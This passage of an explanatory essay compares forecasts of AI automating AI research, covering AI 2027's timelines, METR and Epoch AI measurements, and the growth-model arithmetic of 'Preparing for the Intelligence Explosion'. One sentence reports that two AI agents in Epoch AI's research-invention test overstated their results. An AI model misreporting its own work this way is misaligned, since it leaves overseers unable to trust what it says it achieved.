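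The story in *AI 2027* follows the same pattern. In March 2027, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 speed up algorithmic progress by "only" 4x. Three months later the multiplier is 10x, though removing the remaining human researchers would still slow research by half, mostly because of the loss of their research taste. By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times faster. Progress is also about 50 times faster, so the number of copies and their greater skill do little more than make up for the shortage of chips. In the "race" ending, Agent-5 meets the definition of a superintelligent AI researcher by November.

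### The model that replaced it

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that no longer requires 30 times the agents at 30 times the speed. Its first milestone, the automated coder, only has to replace a company's coding staff using 5% of the company's compute. Coding labour determines how quickly the company can implement experiments, experiment compute limits how many it can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. After full automation, more coding labour helps less and less because chips run short. Kokotajlo notes that in the model, making coders ten times faster helps about as much as having a hundred times as many, which means λ is about 0.5 for coding.

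With median settings, the old model predicted superhuman coders in January 2027, and the new one predicts them in December 2031. About two of those five years come from the new model's assumption that AI will help less before coding is fully automated. The forecasters had unknowingly left diminishing returns out of the old model, which also overestimated how much partly capable AI would speed up research, partly because of a bug. Another year comes from counting experiment compute, which the old timelines model left out. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about a year, and so do updated estimates of AI progress on coding tasks.

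An intelligence explosion is also less likely in the new model. For better research taste alone to sustain one, with no extra chips or coding, each doubling of the AI speed-up must come sooner than the last. Each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before in *AI 2027*, but takes 20% longer than the one before in the new model's median case. Taste alone can still sustain an explosion in 38% of simulations. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste, based on how fast AI systems have passed through the human range at other tasks.

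The project corrected an error in January 2026, which made its forecast takeoff slightly slower again. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows an automated coder within a year and 60% within three years, somewhat higher odds than the model's. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates, and still wants to examine whether steps that must happen in sequence would slow progress more than a shortage of chips would. He didn't expect 2026 to bring much evidence about takeoff.

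### Two tests in late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gathered some evidence about the stage before full automation by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

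This doubling differs from an AI R&D progress multiplier of 2. METR compared Anthropic's overall pace, which includes gains from growing compute, with the company's earlier pace. *AI 2027*'s multiplier compares software progress with and without AI at the same moment. A rough conversion is possible if, as the scenario assumes, half of ordinary progress comes from software. If compute's contribution stayed the same, software progress must have tripled for total progress to double. If AI supplied 80% of that increase, then without AI software would have advanced at 1.4 times its old pace, and 3 divided by 1.4 gives a multiplier of about 2.1.

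OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and passes 2 around the end of the year. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that reality is several months ahead of the scenario, but on the converted figure it is closer to on schedule. Even that fits poorly with the 2025 revision, which moved the forecast for full coding automation about two years later on the view that AI would help less before then.

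The estimate is rough, though. METR gets 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and most of the evidence concerns well-specified tasks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. The published figures don't separate the effect of more copies from the effect of faster or more skilled ones.

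*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that comes closer to measuring research taste. Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper on that method and could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results.

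Epoch AI's test covers only one method, which human researchers had already succeeded in inventing. Many of their colleagues might also have failed on the same budget. But the result fits METR's if current models mostly speed up the coding and running of experiments that people have chosen, as Agent-1 does in the scenario. To stay on *AI 2027*'s schedule, models would have to match the best human researchers at choosing experiments by August 2027. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's test, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores don't measure their ability to invent it.

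## How does "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" turn better AI into a count of researchers?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts better AI as more researchers, with no separate term for skill. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI companies use every improvement in training to run more copies at the same level of ability. They call the copies' combined work "AI research effort" and measure it as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. *AI 2027*, by contrast, gets most of its speed-up from more skilled AI researchers.

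### Twenty-five times more researchers a year

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" calculates how fast the number of AI researchers grows by multiplying two rates. The computing power available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year, an estimate based mainly on Nvidia chips and AI companies' revenue. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the same computing power can run ten times as many copies. For example, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a version of GPT-3.5 in late 2022. By early 2025, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and cost about $0.04 per million tokens, a 500-fold drop. Multiplying the two rates gives about 25-fold growth in the number of AI researchers each year.

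The calculation also assumes that research keeps a constant share of inference compute, and that 25 times as many copies count as 25 times the effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the penalty for working in parallel later, when they estimate how much technological progress that effort produces.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort. This figure comes from dividing AI effort's yearly growth of 2,400%, or 25x, by human effort's 4%. The gap is smaller when measured by doubling time, since AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years. The paper's example starts with 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts. If their number grew 25x a year, they would outnumber the world's roughly 10 million human researchers in 17 months, and everyone alive in three and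 a half years.

The tenfold fall in cost is the less reliable of the two numbers, because price only loosely tracks how much computing a token takes. The GPT-3.5 model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the Llama model has 8 billion, which accounts for a factor of about 22. The remaining factor of 23 must come from better serving software, cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Cheaper chips shouldn't count here, since the 2.5x already covers growth in computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power per dollar improves 1.35x a year, and dividing that out lowers 25x to about 19x.

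"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also gives a theoretical reason for the tenfold figure. Effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, and the paper estimates that each doubling roughly halves the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability. A study of a simple board game supports this ratio. But a footnote in the paper gives a worse ratio for language models, in which halving the compute needed to run a model takes four times the effective training compute. Aschenbrenner uses the same scaling rule. Under this rule, the compute needed to run a model would fall only about 3.2-fold each year, and AI research effort would grow about 8-fold.

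Observed prices have fallen faster than that. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Tenfold is near the bottom of this range. Because the range is so wide, the growth in the number of AI researchers depends heavily on which level of performance the forecaster holds fixed.

Newer data suggest that the 2.5x figure for hardware growth was too low. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold.

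The 4.6x figure combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that inference performance can improve much more than one would expect from arithmetic speed. The index therefore measures hardware, not the ability of the models. It presumably holds the model and its skill constant, since a fair comparison gives each chip the same work.

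The 4.6x should therefore be compared with the 2.5x for hardware rather than the 25x for researchers. Multiplying 4.6x by the tenfold fall in cost to get 46x would count some improvements twice, because better chips are one reason tokens get cheaper. Research's share of the supply may also shrink. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns of a likely shortage of inference compute, particularly for agents, which would raise the price of the best models.

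### What the headcount leaves out

Better training can give a company the old ability at a lower cost or a more able model at the old cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse count only the first, so they think they probably underestimate growth. A fixed number of smarter researchers will often achieve far more than twice as many researchers of the old ability would. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human brains and schooling vary little from one researcher to another, yet in some fields the best people produce hundreds of times as much as their colleagues. A company could also use extra inference compute to let each copy think for longer.

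"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" doesn't estimate how fast effort would grow once AI skill passes the human level. It also leaves out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better prompting and tool use. Anthropic informally estimated these at a further 3x a year, which would raise the growth rate from 25x to 75x a year.

A headcount can also overstate what an AI can do, because an AI that matches many researchers on one task may be useless on another. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that matching one year of AlphaFold's output with laboratory methods would have taken 300 billion hours of research. That is about 150 million working years, but nobody could reassign AlphaFold to 150 million other research jobs.

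The 25x therefore applies only once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. In November 2026 Kelly Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Running more copies of such models doesn't add the missing skill, although better training might.

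### From research effort to a century in a decade

To turn effort into technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology across the whole economy, S is total research effort, and α is a constant that sets the units. The paper takes λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the years 1930 to 2015. At these values, ideas get harder to find so quickly that each doubling of technology requires about nine times the research effort to keep technology growing at the same rate.

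If research effort grows 4% a year, the model settles at technological growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century at that rate improves technology about 3.5-fold. Fitting the century into a decade takes growth of 12.5% a year:

1. Because of the parallel penalty, a tenfold faster pace needs a jump in effort of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5-fold.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that is 29-fold.
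3. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620.

This is where the paper's "600 or more" comes from. Without the initial jump, effort has to double every year, growing about 1,000-fold over the decade.

The conservative scenario goes far beyond this. It assumes that AI matches total human research effort just as a power shortage stops training runs from growing. It also assumes that algorithmic progress and inference compute growth both slow by about 30%. Algorithms then improve 2.5-fold and inference compute doubles each year, so AI research effort grows 5-fold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Technology improves roughly 50-fold, which would take about 315 years at 1.25% a year.

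These results come from advancing the model one year at a time, which is crude when effort grows this fast. Solving the equation continuously raises the required increase in effort to about 2,700-fold if effort grows steadily, and lowers the decade's progress from 315 years to about 280. If algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run AI only at the slower rate in the paper's footnote, effort grows 100,000-fold and the decade brings about 175 years of progress. The conclusion holds under both changes because the forecast increase in effort is far larger than the model requires.

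The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that returns to scaling may fall sharply. It points to signs that larger pretraining runs already bring smaller gains than they used to, and that more of the improvement comes from training models to reason, where gains must also slow eventually.

### Experiments and equipment

The model so far counts only thinking and leaves out the time and equipment that experiments need. More researchers don't make a drug trial run faster, and a million extra chemists are little use without laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by asking for another factor of ten, which raises the required increase in effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

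A footnote gives some support for that allowance. It splits research effort into thinking (weighted 0.7) and physical labour and equipment (weighted 0.3), based on labour's share of spending on research and development. If the physical inputs don't grow, the initial jump needed in thinking rises from 21.5-fold to 80-fold, and the growth needed afterwards rises from 40% a year to 57%. Over a decade, thinking would have to grow about 7,400-fold, 12 times the original 620-fold.

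"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compares this requirement with its forecast, and puts the low end of the forecast at a "ten billion-fold" increase. Both the PDF and the web version use that phrase, but the paper's table gives ten million. The table is consistent with growth of 5x a year, which compounds to about ten million in a decade, while ten billion would take 10x a year. Ten million is still a thousand times the required 10,000.

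The split between thinking and equipment assumes that enough thought can always make up for missing equipment. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favorable assumption, an idea they credit to Trammell. AI researchers first do the work that they can divide up, and the remaining work depends increasingly on experiments that must happen in sequence. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort speeds up progress just 13 times, and they concede that on this model "the case no longer seems clear", especially once ideas also get harder to find.

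Research effort reaches a ten-million-fold increase only at the end of the decade, and progress over the ten years averages about seven times the normal pace. That gives about 70 years of progress in a decade, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The paper's aggressive scenario, in which effort keeps growing 25-fold a year, gives about 130 years.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" gives several replies to the general objection. With so much thought available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research to designing the best experiments. AI researchers could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, while people, and later robots, ran many more of the remaining experiments. Fast fields could also make up for slow ones, although the paper acknowledges that averaging is not so simple, because a sector that becomes much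 more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, once employed a large part of the American workforce and now produces less than 1% of US GDP. These replies suggest that the logarithmic model is too pessimistic, but the paper doesn't quantify them.

### The software feedback loop

The forecast of a century of progress in a decade does not require AI to speed up its own development. In the conservative scenario, algorithms improve more slowly than they did in early 2025, and much of the growth comes from adding chips. A software feedback loop is a separate possibility, in which better AI software does more AI research, which produces even better software on the same hardware.

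Most technologies that help their own inventors produce no such explosion. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox designing the next photocopier, but the gain died out almost at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse give AI software a roughly even chance of producing an explosion. They also see plenty of room for improvement, since they roughly estimate that a language model needs 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human uses by adulthood.

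Whether the loop accelerates depends on r, the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If doubling performance doubles the number of AI researchers and r is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer. With fixed hardware and no parallel penalty, the formula gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes a year |
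|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% shorter | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years |

Published estimates cover this whole range. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in work for Forethought, put r at about 1.2. *AI 2027* puts it at about 4, arguing that measures of efficiency miss new capabilities. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett put it near or below 1 once they count the contribution of computing power.

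Much of the gap between 1.2 and 4 depends on how much weight skill is given. Efficiency data measure how much compute a company needs to reach an old level of performance, so a doubling of efficiency counts as twice the copies. But the same improvement could instead make each copy more capable. If skill explains the whole gap, each doubling of efficiency must equal 3.3 doublings of the workforce, or about ten times as many researchers. That is possible if a slightly better researcher can solve problems that no number of weaker ones could. Past efficiency gains can't confirm this, because they measure the compute needed for abilities that models already had.

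The objection about computing power, by contrast, would lower r. An r of 1.2 falls below 1 if more than a sixth of past software gains came from the labs' growing stock of chips rather than from their researchers. The loop could not count on those gains, because it is defined as running on fixed hardware.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since the AI researchers multiply but never become more intelligent. He treats these models as something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its researchers to make AI smarter and would presumably do some of both. But gains in intelligence are hard to model, as nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence.

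Ord also questions how the usual equations describe what happens if the loop does accelerate. In them, any such acceleration leads to infinite growth at a fixed date. Nobody expects that literally, but it makes the last stages of the explosion look almost instantaneous. In the equations, each improvement feeds back into research immediately, but in reality somebody has to design, train and start using the next system first. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

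Suppose AI capability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of its current level. Capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after four cycles. The continuous version of the same equation reaches infinity in the time of a single cycle. If every cycle takes the same amount of time, growth can be much faster than exponential, but capability never becomes infinite by any date. It can do so only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

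Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no cycle could take less than three months, growth would level off at sixteenfold a year. Ord thinks real generation times will also reach a minimum. More copies of the AI researchers could increase what each cycle achieves, but they wouldn't shorten a three-month training run.
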